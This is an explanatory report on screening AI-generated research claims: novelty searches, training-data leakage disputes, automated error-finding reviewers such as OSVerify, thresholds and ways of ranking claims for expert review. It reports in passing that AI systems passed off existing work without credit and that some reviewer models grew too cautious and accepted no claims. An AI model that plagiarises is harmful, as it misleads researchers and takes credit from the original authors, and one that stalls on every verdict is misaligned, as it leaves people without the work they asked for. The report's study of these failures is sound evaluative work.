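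Even at that rate, many known results would get through if most candidates were already known. If 900 of 1,000 candidates were known, ClaimNov would let through about 31 of them and about 98 of the 100 new ones, so nearly a quarter of the candidates that passed would be known results.

### Borrowing without credit

Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to look for copying in 50 AI-generated research documents. The experts found that 24 percent either paraphrased existing work or borrowed heavily from it without acknowledgement, and the original authors confirmed the overlap. Reviewers don't usually start by suspecting plagiarism, which may be why they miss it. The figure is a reason to search carefully, but the sample is small and the models are now old, so it shouldn't be taken as an estimate for current systems.

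Mathematicians have the same complaint. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* warns that models trained on published work often fail to cite the people whose work they combine. Scientific American reports that after experts found uncredited ideas in two of Astra's August results, OpenAI changed its statement that the problems had seen no progress for at least a decade.

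### Penadés's unpublished hypothesis

José Penadés's laboratory spent most of a decade working out that some drug-resistant bacteria acquire tails from viruses and use them like keys to get into other species. According to Google DeepMind, when Co-Scientist produced the same explanation, Penadés first thought someone had got into his computer, and he emailed Google to ask whether the system had seen his files. The company said it had not.

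That answers the question about his private files, but published papers could also have revealed the answer, an objection New Scientist raised in 2025. In 2023 his group had described in the journal *Cell Host & Microbe* how mobile pieces of bacterial DNA steal tails from phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. The group had not published that these pieces of DNA can use tails from many different phages, which explains how they reach so many species. Penadés replied that everything had been published, but in separate pieces, and that the system had put them together.

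The reply is reasonable, but accepting it means accepting much of the objection too. Co-Scientist seems to have combined published steps and independently reached a conclusion that only one laboratory knew. That is still useful, since the people who knew those papers best had taken years to reach the same conclusion. But it is weaker evidence that the system could solve a problem when nobody has published the steps to the solution. A good test would be to ask the system the same question several times, without access to the 2023 paper and using a model trained before that paper appeared.

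### The drafts in Codex

Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had worked for almost a year, with much help from Claude and Codex, on whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) reports that they had a breakthrough on 15 August 2026. Their main result was about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, with an outside force acting on the fluid. On 8 September OpenAI announced its own result on the full Navier–Stokes equations, also with an outside force.

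In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), OpenAI says it began training the model on 28 August and launched the agents on 1 September, after hearing rumours that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved. It later realised that the rumours were about Buckmaster and Alpöge. It denies that anyone at the company saw the pair's work early, and says the proofs differ significantly. Its agents had also solved a version of the Euler problem without an outside force, a different result from the pair's.

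Buckmaster says that OpenAI told him the model did not look up user data, but that the company did not answer when he asked again about training. In public, OpenAI at first did not rule out an influence from anonymised usage data, then ruled out any influence from his prompts over the previous two months. It made the second statement to the New York Times the evening after the announcement, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*.

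If the later statement is accurate, it covers the August breakthrough, the period that matters most. But Buckmaster says he and Alpöge put drafts into Codex throughout the project, so the statement doesn't cover months of earlier work. It also mentions only Buckmaster's prompts, not Alpöge's.

By default, OpenAI trains on content from individual ChatGPT and Codex accounts unless the user opts out, but not on content from business accounts, according to Clubic's *OpenAI accusé d'avoir doublé des chercheurs sur un problème mathématique hors norme*. Drafts could therefore reach a model, so it is fair to ask whether these ones did, though the policy doesn't show that they did.

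Both results depend on an outside force, but this is weak evidence of leakage because the similarity has other possible explanations. Buckmaster attributes much of his success to earlier work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, according to Smithsonian Magazine. OpenAI's agents may have found that work too, since they could read a saved copy of the internet. OpenAI also says it set agents to work on every version of the official problem, including the one they solved. It would be much stronger evidence if the two results shared details that appeared only in the drafts, such as an unusual choice of constants or, best of all, a mistake.

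| Evidence | Who has it | What it could show |
|---|---|---|
| Account types and privacy settings | Both sides | Whether OpenAI's rules allowed training on the drafts |
| Training data for the model and its predecessors | OpenAI | Whether the drafts, or data derived from them, went in |
| The agents' prompts, messages and saved web pages | OpenAI | Where the key ideas first appeared, and whether anyone supplied them |
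| Dated drafts | Buckmaster and Alpöge | Unpublished details to look for in OpenAI's proof and logs |
| A repeat run on a model trained without the drafts | Only OpenAI could do it | Whether the system could reach the result without them |

An independent auditor with access to the training data and the logs could settle most of this. The search would have to go back to the start of the project and cover both researchers' accounts. Finding the drafts in the training data would show that leakage was possible, but not that it affected the result. Finding nothing would be strong evidence against leakage, provided the auditor could also trace data that OpenAI had rewritten or stripped of names. OpenAI says it offered to show the pair all its prompts, which would help establish whether humans gave the model hints, but not whether it was trained on the drafts.

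Repeating the run would be the most direct test of whether the drafts mattered, but it would be expensive. OpenAI executives put the cost of the original effort in the millions of dollars, excluding the cost of training another model, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). No independent audit seems to have appeared by late November 2026, when La Opinión still described the facts as uncertain.

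The two sides also disagree about credit, but their accounts don't help determine where the proof came from. In Willison's summary, Buckmaster says OpenAI offered to let him write a paper on its result, but without Alpöge as a co-author. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* reports that Sébastien Bubeck, the OpenAI researcher who led the talks, denies trying to take away Alpöge's credit for his own work and has apologised for one remark.

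Nobody disputes that OpenAI started work on the problem because of a rumour. A competitor who hears a rumour that a problem has been solved learns that it is worth attacking. Willison compares this with computer security, where word of an unpatched flaw can be enough for someone to set agents looking for it. The claim record should therefore mention such tips under human contribution. Checkers also need to be careful when they ask experts about an unpublished result, since the question can start a rumour.

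### Protecting unpublished work

Andreas Thom, a mathematician at TU Dresden, has raised a similar concern. He had spent months discussing related problems with ChatGPT before Astra produced the first known "non-sofic" group, an object in abstract algebra. He asked OpenAI whether those sessions had entered the training data and says its answer was misleading, according to the technology site Notebookcheck. OpenAI had not publicly responded when the site reported this.

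The law gives researchers in this position limited help. Im (2026) explains in *The Million-Dollar Question of AI-Driven Research* that copyright protects the wording of a draft but not its ideas. Trade secret law may not apply if a court decides that putting work into an AI system meant giving up the work's secrecy. The platform writes its own terms of service. Some courts treat privacy policies as notices, not contracts, although US regulators can still act against misleading policies.

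Prevention is more practical. Mondaq's *AI, Attribution And A Race To Solve Decades Long Maths Problems* recommends keeping records from the first day of who defined the problem, made the key decisions and checked the AI's output. NDTV's *OpenAI's 377 Math Findings 'Destroyed Careers Of Young Mathematicians'* reports that Buckmaster still uses Claude and has access to Codex, but no longer enters ideas he considers original. He also worries that reviewers may use language models to summarise other people's grant proposals, which would expose ideas even if the applicants never used AI. A leakage check limited to the authors' own accounts would miss that route.

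## Screening out wrong results with automated reviewers

A search for earlier work removes already published results, but many of the remaining candidates will be wrong. An automated reviewer can check every candidate first and reject those with a serious error, so that experts read only the ones that pass.

The reviewer can err by rejecting a valid candidate or by passing an invalid one. The false rejection rate (FNR in technical papers) is the share of valid candidates that it rejects, and the true rejection rate (TNR) is the share of invalid candidates that it rejects.

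### What a screen should aim for

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is a misleading target when valid results are rare. Suppose 100 of 2,000 candidates are valid. A screen that rejects everything is right 95 percent of the time but finds none of the valid candidates. A screen that keeps 95 of the valid candidates and rejects 1,710 of the 1,900 invalid ones is right 90 percent of the time but is far more useful.

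*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) proposes a better target, which is to reject as many invalid candidates as possible while keeping the false rejection rate within a limit set by the operator. The limit applies to false rejections because they can lose a discovery without anyone noticing, whereas wrongly passing a candidate takes up some of an expert's time.

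The number of expert reviews for each valid result kept is

1 + (1 − p)(1 − TNR) / (p(1 − FNR))

where *p* is the base rate. The 1 is the review of the valid result itself. The fraction is the number of invalid candidates that pass for each valid one that passes.

If 5 percent of candidates are valid, experts need 20 reviews per valid result without a screen. A screen that wrongly rejects 5 percent of valid candidates reduces this to 13 reviews if it rejects 40 percent of invalid ones, and to 3 if it rejects 90 percent. In the example of 2,000 candidates, 95 valid ones pass either screen, along with 1,140 invalid ones at the 40 percent rate and 190 at the 90 percent rate. If only one candidate in 200 is valid, even the better screen leaves about 22 reviews per valid result.

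The limit on false rejections is essential because a screen can do well on the formula while rejecting many valid results. For example, a screen that rejects 99 percent of invalid candidates and half of the valid ones needs only about 1.4 reviews per valid result. The formula also treats every review as the same amount of work, but the errors that get past a screen are probably subtler than average and take longer to find.

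### How OSVerify works

Nie and colleagues at Stanford University built a system called OSVerify to meet this target. It relies on the idea that judging whether a given step is wrong is easier than finding the wrong step in a long argument.

OSVerify first uses a language model to split the solution into two consecutive parts, then split each part again unless it is too simple to divide. This gives up to seven pieces to examine: the whole solution, its halves and quarters.

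Next, the model checks the solution for errors one piece at a time. For each piece, it receives the problem, the full solution and the piece to concentrate on, then lists possible mistakes and why each might invalidate the solution. Many of these will be false alarms, but the next step is meant to remove them.

The model then validates each proposed error separately. It labels the error as not real, minor or substantial, and repeats the judgement 16 times. The error's score is the share of votes for "substantial", and the solution's score is that of its worst error.

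Finally, OSVerify rejects every solution whose score reaches a threshold. The operator picks the threshold that rejects the most invalid solutions without exceeding the limit on false rejections.

One solution in the test data shows why a specific claim is easier to check. The problem concerns a large rectangle divided into smaller ones, no three of which share a corner. The rest of the proof depends on the claim that every cut must then run all the way across. A square with one rectangle filling its top half and two smaller squares side by side below disproves this, because no three pieces share a corner but the cut between the lower squares stops halfway up.

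Expert annotators had originally labelled that solution and 41 others as valid. Nie and colleagues changed the labels of five of the 42, including that one. Without the corrections, the test would have counted a reviewer as wrong for rejecting any of these five.

Nie and colleagues tested the main idea on research-level problems. They measured how often a model's score ranked a bad item above a good one, where guessing would give 0.5. The rate was 0.68 when the model judged whole solutions and 0.90 when it judged proposed errors. However, another AI model, GPT-6 Astra, decided which proposed errors were real, so the 0.90 partly measures agreement between two models.

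Finding an error in a solution can be harder than solving the problem. *Can Language Models Falsify?* (Sinha et al., 2025) gave models incorrect programs from coding competitions and asked for an input that would make each one fail. The best models found one for fewer than 9 percent of the programs, although their ratings suggested they could solve up to 48 percent of the problems. These models are now old, but the result supports using more computing power to search for errors, as OSVerify does.

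### Results with deliberately weak models

Nie and colleagues ran most of their tests with two relatively weak models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-5-mini. The latest models might solve the test problems themselves, which would hide how hard it is to check a result that is beyond the reviewer. The choice of weaker models is sensible, but these tests can't show how well a stronger model would check results at the limit of its ability.

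The main baseline was voting, in which a model judges the whole solution 16 times and the screen rejects the solution if enough votes are negative. The table gives true rejection rates for gpt-oss-120b with false rejections limited to 5 percent. The last column shows results for a validator that Nie and colleagues trained further on 1,687 labelled examples of proposed errors.

| Test set | Valid and invalid solutions | Voting | OSVerify | OSVerify, trained validator |
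|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam100 (competition problems) | 50 and 58 | 38% | 70% | 90% |
| Hard2Verify (competition problems) | 37 and 163 | 69% | 85% | 83% |
| FirstProof-Eval (research problems from the First Proof contest) | 35 and 59 | 36% | 58% | 62% |

On average, OSVerify left experts with 46 percent fewer invalid solutions than voting did, or 57 percent fewer with the trained validator. On the research problems, if 5 percent of solutions were valid, that would reduce the number of reviews per valid result from about 14 to about 9. OSVerify also beat voting when both used the same amount of computing, and it still did better when the number of votes was raised from 16 to 64.

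The size of the gain is less certain. In these tests, Nie and colleagues chose each threshold using the same solutions on which they measured the result, which tends to make a screen look more effective than it is. The samples are also small. With 35 valid research solutions, a 5 percent limit allows only one false rejection.

Another weakness of Putnam100 is that a reviewer could do well partly by recognising polished writing. Its valid solutions are official ones from the competition's archive, while AI models wrote all the invalid ones. Hard2Verify avoids this because models wrote all of its solutions. There, with gpt-5-mini, OSVerify scored only slightly higher than voting, at 86 percent against 83 percent.

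### Real mistakes in sound papers

For research papers, Nie and colleagues switched to the strongest commercial models. OSVerify, an automated reviewer, found the mistakes in eleven OpenAI preprints mentioned earlier. Human experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal models had missed.

A screen that rejects every candidate with an error might have rejected all 11 papers, even though their main results were sound. A better rule is to return the candidate with its error report, let the developer attempt a repair, and then screen it again. The developer's system can do much of that work before an expert sees the paper.

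OSVerify also found a mistake in a draft about the Manin constant, the subject of a conjecture in number theory that had been open for more than 50 years. People had missed the mistake, as had 12 rounds of review with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra Pro. One of OSVerify's developers is an author of that paper, so this was not an independent trial. The cases are good evidence that OSVerify can find subtle errors. But Nie and colleagues don't give the number of false alarms in any of these reviews, so a laboratory can't use them to estimate how much time its experts would spend dismissing false alarms.

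### From 700 Erdős problems to four new answers

In a Google DeepMind study, *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) ran Aletheia, a mathematics agent built on Gemini Deep Think, on all 700 problems then marked open on Thomas Bloom's Erdős website. Aletheia's built-in reviewer picked out the answers that seemed correct. Mathematicians then discarded the obvious failures, and specialists examined the rest.

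| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Answers flagged as potentially correct | 212 |
| Answers that people could grade as right or wrong | 200 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct and answering the intended question | 13 |
| Apparently new | 4 |

The 12 answers excluded before grading were ambiguous, for example because the question was open-ended. Of the 200 that remained, 137 were fundamentally flawed.

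Another 50 were correct proofs of the wrong statement. Some problems contained copying errors, and a few were already flawed in Erdős's own papers. More often, Aletheia picked the wrong meaning of a technical term because nobody had given it the definitions on Bloom's site. Formal proof checking would not have caught these errors, since the proofs were valid for the statements as Aletheia interpreted them. A screen should include the source's definitions and check separately that the candidate answers the intended question.

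The count of new answers fell as the team searched the literature and consulted outside experts. It was nine at one point, five in the paper's first version and four in the version of 5 February 2026. Feng and colleagues add that some of the apparently new answers are at the level of exercises for graduate students.

*From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, explains why 13 out of 700 is not a success rate. The 13 include solutions that already existed in the literature, and nobody had independently confirmed that all 700 problems were unsolved.

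People had to review 212 answers to find 13 that were correct and relevant. That is about 16 answers reviewed for each correct and relevant one, and 53 for each new result. But the false rejection rate is unknown because nobody graded the 488 answers that Aletheia did not flag. Even if experts graded 60 of those answers, chosen at random, and found none valid, the rest could still plausibly contain more than 20 valid answers, which is more than the study found.

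The results for Bolzano, a system from Charles University in Prague, have the same gap. *Bolzano* (Zámečník, Kripner and colleagues, 2026) reports about 3,800 attempts at open problems taken from research papers. The system flagged 485 answers as promising, and the team estimates, partly from language models' own assessments, that 214 of them solved the problem. For one group of 420 problems, the team counted only results that the source papers' authors had confirmed. The system flagged 41 answers in this group, and the authors confirmed four, although they reviewed only the main idea for two of these. The team did not systematically review the answers that Bolzano left unflagged, and it acknowledges that the screen may have missed useful ones.

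### Reviewers that do not decide

A screen is useful only if it reaches decisions. *Propose, Critique, Falsify*, a benchmark presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, tested five leading models in pipelines where several agents examine claims about biomedicine, simulated statistical experiments and scientific novelty. The aim was to lower the false discovery rate, the share of accepted claims that are false.

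Models often answered "uncertain". In many conditions they accepted no claims, so there was no false discovery rate to calculate. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o became too cautious, while GPT-5.4 accepted nearly every claim and had a false discovery rate of 75 percent. Because it accepted so many, this figure mostly reflects the share of false claims in the test. Having each model repeatedly refine its own work raised its false discovery rate.

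An operator has to decide in advance how to treat candidates marked "uncertain". If they pass, the screen loses no valid results but saves experts little work. If the screen rejects them, the false rejection rate rises. OSVerify handles this by counting votes on specific errors, so an uncertain reviewer produces a middling score and the threshold determines whether the candidate passes.

*Propose, Critique, Falsify* concludes that pipeline design alone cannot remove these biases. OSVerify outperformed voting with the same underlying model, which suggests that design can still help a lot, at least in mathematics. But OSVerify also needed solutions with known labels to set its threshold, so its results do not clearly show that design alone is enough.

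### How many errors reviewers find

The early results were poor. In May 2025, *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* introduced SPOT, a collection of 83 published papers containing 91 errors that had led to corrections or retractions. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1 percent of the errors. Only 6.1 percent of the errors it reported were genuine, so someone would have had to check about 16 reported errors to find a real one. Models also rarely found the same error twice in eight runs.

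Newer models find many more errors. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on 29 of SPOT's errors, all in equations or proofs in mathematics and computer science. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55.2 percent of them in a single pass. Google's tool, which runs the same model on separate parts of the paper and gives harder parts more computing time, found 89.7 percent.

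These scores are not directly comparable with the 21.1 percent. The subset leaves out problems such as duplicated figures, which make up much of SPOT, and the newer test accepted any logically equivalent description of an error, while the original required a closer match. Most of the improvement is probably real, but Jayaram and colleagues give no precision figure for this test, so the share of reported errors that were false is unknown.

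In their surveys of authors who tried an earlier version of the tool, only 56 percent of respondents at STOC, a theoretical computer science conference, and 65 percent at ICML found its feedback mostly or entirely factual. Yet 12 percent of the STOC respondents and 35 percent of those at ICML said it found theoretical errors that took more than an hour to fix. An outside expert who has to judge hundreds of unfamiliar candidates can't dismiss false alarms as quickly as authors who know their paper well.

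Running a reviewer repeatedly finds more errors but also produces more false alarms. Jayaram and colleagues give the example of a model that, in each pass, raises ten issues and has a 10 percent chance of catching a critical error. After ten passes, a person would have to read about 100 issues to find one that matters.

A newer model is not necessarily better at screening papers. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. About 94 percent of GPT-5.4's criticisms were sound, compared with 89 percent for the older GPT-5.2. But GPT-5.4 raised only 27 percent of the points that human reviewers had made, while GPT-5.2 raised 32 percent. A laboratory that switched to the newer model would get fewer false alarms but miss more problems.

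### Errors that generator and reviewer share

A model that reviews its own proof may miss mistakes for the same reason it made them. In *The Self-Verification Cliff*, Jain tested two families of models on 86 competition problems with whole-number answers. When given eight attempts at a problem, the models produced the correct answer far more often than they could identify it. Aletheia's screen had a related weakness, since 137 of the 212 answers it let through were fundamentally flawed.

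When AI agents share notes, a mistake can spread from one to the others. In Bolzano, several agents work on a proof in parallel while a reviewer agent checks their ideas and decides what to keep for the next round. Zámečník and colleagues warn that once this reviewer accepts a false lemma, later agents may repeat it with increasing confidence. A final reviewer should therefore be given the original question and the finished proof, but not the agents' notes.

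Reviewing a paper with several different models catches more errors than using one. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and tested a range of models and two commercial review tools on them. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30, but the systems together caught 93. Rerunning the same model three times found no additional errors, so the gain came from using different systems.

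All seven errors that every system missed were omissions. In one paper, for instance, Litvak had removed the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system flagged the omission. If the 11 systems in the main comparison had made mistakes independently, together they would almost certainly have caught every error. The seven misses suggest a shared weakness that adding another similar model probably wouldn't fix.

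A checklist of what each kind of paper must contain is a more promising remedy. Ma proposes something similar, a "blueprint" that accompanies a paper and lists its claims, evidence and assumptions and how they are connected. Missing items would then be visible, although authors would have more work to do.

Combining reviewers also produces many more comments. The 11 systems in Litvak's comparison raised about 3,600, or some 360 per paper before removing duplicates, and nobody checked how many were correct. Rejecting a candidate whenever any reviewer objects would be a mistake. When Nie and colleagues applied this rule to 16 judgements from one model, it exceeded even a 10 percent limit on false rejections on both Putnam100 and FirstProof-Eval. It is safer to collect proposed errors from several different models and then check each error separately.

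### Setting the threshold on a small sample

To set a threshold, an operator needs a sample of results that experts have confirmed as valid. The simplest method is to run the screen on the whole sample, note the highest score, and reject only new candidates that score above it. The sample has to be large enough for that highest score to be a reliable guide.

If a reviewer wrongly rejected 5 percent of valid results, the chance that it would reject none of *n* valid results would be 0.95 to the power *n*. This chance first falls below 10 percent at 45 results, which is therefore the required size. An operator who uses 45 has at most a 10 percent risk of setting a threshold that breaks the 5 percent limit.

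| Limit on false rejections | Confirmed valid results needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 22 |
| 5% | 45 |
| 1% | 230 |

A larger sample allows a less cautious threshold. Nie and colleagues used 100 valid Putnam solutions and accepted the same 10 percent risk, which let them set the threshold at the second-highest score among them. They then applied it to Putnam100, which shares no problems with the sample. OSVerify rejected 45 of the 58 invalid solutions and 2 of the 50 valid ones. Voting rejected nothing, because at least two of the 100 valid solutions had received 16 negative votes out of 16, so no solution could score above the threshold.

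Finding enough valid results can be difficult. If 5 percent of candidates are valid, experts would have to check about 900 to find 45 valid ones. Published proofs are much easier to obtain, but they tend to be more polished than AI-generated candidates, so a threshold based on them may reject too many rough but valid proofs. AI-generated results that experts have already confirmed or repaired are a better choice. The operator should repeat the process after any change to the reviewing model, its instructions or the field, because the calculation applies only when new candidates resemble the sample.

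Experts should also read a random sample of the candidates that the screen rejects. In the example of 2,000 candidates, about 3 in every 1,000 rejected candidates would be valid if the screen worked as intended, and about 30 if it wrongly rejected half of the valid candidates. A sample of 100 rejected candidates would therefore probably reveal a failure that large, but it would be too small to confirm that the screen was still rejecting less than 5 percent of valid candidates.

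## Deciding which claims experts should examine first

Experts need an order in which to examine the candidates that survive a search and a screen. A simple rule is to estimate how much each hour of an expert's time is likely to gain, and to start with the highest figure:

priority = (probability that the claim is right × value if it is right) / expert hours needed to check it

Suppose an expert in theoretical computer science has three AI-generated claims to check. The first is a proof that P does not equal NP, which would settle the field's most famous question, whether every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve. The second is a proof that a common method for scheduling operating theatres always comes within 10 percent of the best timetable. The third is a network of 40 points that disproves a minor conjecture. The table gives value in units of one routine publishable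 result, and all its numbers are invented.

| Claim | Probability right | Value if right | Hours to check | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P does not equal NP | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 100 | 0.01 |
| Scheduling proof | 20% | 50 | 40 | 0.25 |
| Counterexample | 30% | 5 | 2 | 0.75 |

The counterexample comes first, although it is worth the least. In the 40 hours it would take to check the scheduling proof, the expert could check 20 claims like the counterexample and expect to gain 30 units instead of 10.

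The probability is the least reliable part of this calculation. If the P versus NP proof had a 1 in 100 chance of being right, its priority would be 1 and it would go to the top. Few people can tell 1 in 100 from 1 in 10,000 by instinct, so it is better to start from a track record. In the earlier screening example, about a third of the candidates that passed the better screen were valid, so a third is a sensible starting estimate for each of them. An AI system's confidence scores would also help if they were reliable. Google DeepMind cites the example of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and gives a confidence score for each part, but says that providing such scores for open-ended scientific reasoning is an unsolved problem.

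Value is partly a matter of taste, although a prize gives a rough idea of how much other people want an answer. A claim's value also depends on who is already relying on it. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) argues that an unchecked idea does little harm while everyone treats it as provisional. The risk grows once an experiment, an analysis or another claim depends on the idea. We can include this in the rule by adding the loss that a check would prevent, multiplied by the probability that the claim is wrong. If hospitals were about to build software on the scheduling proof, and a mistake would waste work worth 25 units, the check would be worth 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 25 = 30 units. Its priority would triple to 0.75, the same as the counterexample's.

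The order changes if the goal is to remove as much uncertainty as possible. Lei You (2026), in *Epistemic Throughput*, models a low-effort screen followed by a limited number of high-effort checks, and measures how much uncertainty the checks remove. Settling a claim that is equally likely to be true or false removes 1 bit. Checking the counterexample would remove about 0.88 bits, and checking the P versus NP proof about 0.0015, because everyone already expects the proof to fail. This measure suits someone who wants to know which claims in a large collection are true, but a laboratory or funder usually cares more about some answers than others.

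### Which test to run first

Most claims go through several tests, and the order affects the total time required. Suppose a one-hour literature search removes 30 percent of candidates and a 20-hour expert reading removes 60 percent. If the search comes first, every candidate takes one hour and the remaining 70 percent take another 20, for an average of 1 + 0.7 × 20 = 15 hours. If the reading comes first, the average is 20 + 0.4 × 1 = 20.4 hours. Either way, 28 percent of candidates pass both tests, but searching first saves 5,400 hours per 1,000 candidates.

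In general, the test that takes the fewest hours per rejected candidate should go first. The search takes one hour and rejects 30 percent of candidates, which is about 3.3 hours per rejection. The reading takes 20 hours and rejects 60 percent, which is about 33 hours per rejection. A one-hour check that rejects only 2 percent should come after the reading, even though it is quicker to run, because it takes 50 hours per rejection.

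The calculation assumes that each test rejects the same share of candidates wherever it comes in the order. This assumption fails if two tests detect the same mistakes, because the later one will then reject a smaller share. The limit on false rejections also has to apply to all the tests combined, since two tests that each reject 5 percent of valid results can together reject nearly 10 percent.

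A quick first test can raise the priority of a claim that is unlikely to be true. Many failed proofs about P and NP use an argument that would also prove something known to be false, and an expert may be able to spot this quickly. If an hour's check caught 99 percent of wrong proofs and never rejected a right one, the average time needed to check the P versus NP claim would fall from 100 hours to about 2. Its priority would rise to 0.5, ahead of the scheduling proof in its original form, even though the expert would still expect the P versus NP proof to fail.

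### Ranking by comparison

Some claims are hard to put numbers on. A judge can still compare two at a time and choose the more promising one, and software can turn many such choices into a ranking. A common method is the Elo system, which comes from chess. *SciArena* (2025), a platform that compares AI models on questions about scientific literature, sets out the standard formula. If two hypotheses have ratings *A* and *B*, the expected chance that the first one wins is

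1 / (1 + 10^((*B* − *A*)/400))

Two hypotheses with equal ratings each have a 50 percent chance of winning a match, and one rated 200 points above its opponent has about a 76 percent chance. After each match, the winner's rating rises by *K* × (1 − its predicted chance of winning) and the loser's falls by the same amount, where *K* controls how fast ratings change. With *K* at 32, a hypothesis rated 1200 that beats another rated 1200 rises to 1216. If it then beats one rated 1400, which it had about a 26 percent chance of doing, it gains another 24 points.

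Because ratings change after every match, the same results in a different order can produce different ratings. The closely related Bradley–Terry model avoids this by giving each hypothesis a strength and finding the strengths that best fit all the results at once. A hypothesis with twice the strength of another should win two out of three matches between them.

A hundred hypotheses make 4,950 possible pairs, so a system has to choose which ones to compare. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google's hypothesis generator does this with a tournament. Every new hypothesis starts with a rating of 1200. A language model judges each match on novelty, correctness and testability, and matches are more likely between similar hypotheses and for new or highly rated ones. Low-ranked hypotheses get a single quick comparison, while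 high-ranked ones get a simulated debate over several turns. Another part of the system then writes new hypotheses by combining, simplifying or improving the top-ranked ones. The originals stay in the tournament, so a bad revision cannot replace a good hypothesis.

The debates reduce a known bias in language-model judges, whose choice between two hypotheses can depend on the order in which they appear. Gottweis and colleagues changed the order in 2,000 matches. With a simple prompt, Gemini 2.0 Flash tended to favour whichever hypothesis came second. The debate format almost removed this bias, and also helped the model pick the better of two highly rated ideas more accurately.

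Elo ratings are only relative, though. Each match moves points from one hypothesis to another, so the top entry in a pool of bad ideas can have a high rating. *Bayes-Entropy Collaborative Driven Agents for Research Hypotheses Generation and Optimization* (2025) partly addresses this by comparing each hypothesis with the abstract of a real paper on the same question, which gives the ratings a fixed reference point. But the judge is still a language model, so the comparison can't show that a hypothesis is true.

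### Are Co-Scientist's top hypotheses better?

Gottweis and colleagues tested the ratings on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. They treated each question as a research goal and grouped the system's answers into bands of 50 Elo points. Answers in higher bands were right more often, which is good evidence that the ratings contain some information about correctness. But the top-rated answer to each question was right only 78.4 percent of the time, even though a multiple-choice question is much easier to judge than an open hypothesis.

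In another test, closer to real research, they took 200 examples from recent biology papers and asked the system to rediscover each paper's hypothesis without seeing it. They then checked how often the scores from the system's written reviews, not its Elo ratings, ranked a correct idea above an incorrect one. The standard reviews did so about 52 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50. Reviews that drew on lessons from earlier rounds raised this to about 60 percent. The gap between these results and the exam scores is a reason not to rely on the exam scores when ranking new ideas.

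The same examples showed that a reviewer without web search can overrate novelty. All the ideas had already been published, but the reviewer gave them an average novelty score of 6.14 out of 10 without search and 2.38 with it.

Other results in the paper are less informative. Across 203 research goals, the top ratings rose the longer the system ran, which shows that later hypotheses won more matches but not that they were closer to the truth. Gottweis and colleagues caution that the ratings do not rest on independent ground truth. They also asked experts to rank the output of Co-Scientist and three ordinary models on 11 goals. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, but this was only slightly better than 2.5, which is always the average across four systems. The laboratory tests of its drug suggestions do not show whether higher-ranked suggestions are more likely to work, because experts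 chose the drugs from the top of the list and the paper reports no tests of low-ranked ones.

### When researchers carried out the ideas

Better evidence about rankings comes from an experiment that followed ideas through to their results. For *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each an idea on a topic the researcher had chosen. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas, and an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written the other 24. Nearly all concerned new ways of prompting language models. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each carrying out the assigned ideas and wrote short papers on them. Then 58 reviewers, who did not know where the ideas came from, wrote 181 reviews of the papers.

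An earlier group of experts had already scored the same ideas before anyone tried them. The table gives average scores out of 10.

| Measure | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

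The AI ideas initially scored significantly higher than the human ideas on all four measures, but their scores then fell significantly further. They finished behind the human ideas, though with only 43 projects the final difference was not statistically significant. Counting every review as a separate data point makes the difference significant on several measures, but that analysis is weaker because four or five reviews of the same project are not independent.

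For ranking claims, the correlation between the two sets of scores matters more than the comparison between people and AI. The correlation was weak in most cases, and for the AI ideas it was moderately negative on excitement, so the ideas that most excited the first reviewers tended to score lower on excitement once someone had tried them.

The reviews suggest why. Before the experiments, reviewers often assumed that a method would work and judged how interesting that would be. Afterwards they could see whether it had worked, and they noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs. Reviewers praised one AI idea because native speakers would rate the results, but the researcher who carried it out used automated ratings to save time and money. Researchers made the same change to five other AI ideas. Leaving out all six did not change the conclusions.

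The study covers a narrow subject, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now an old model, so the size of the fall may not apply to current systems. The difficulty of predicting results is more likely to persist because human experts gave the scores.

### Forecasting results

A model can learn to make these forecasts from past results. The task in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) was to pick which of two competing ideas from conference papers had performed better on standard tests. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs of ideas and gave it a tool for finding related papers. They then tested it on 1,585 pairs published after the underlying model's training data ended.

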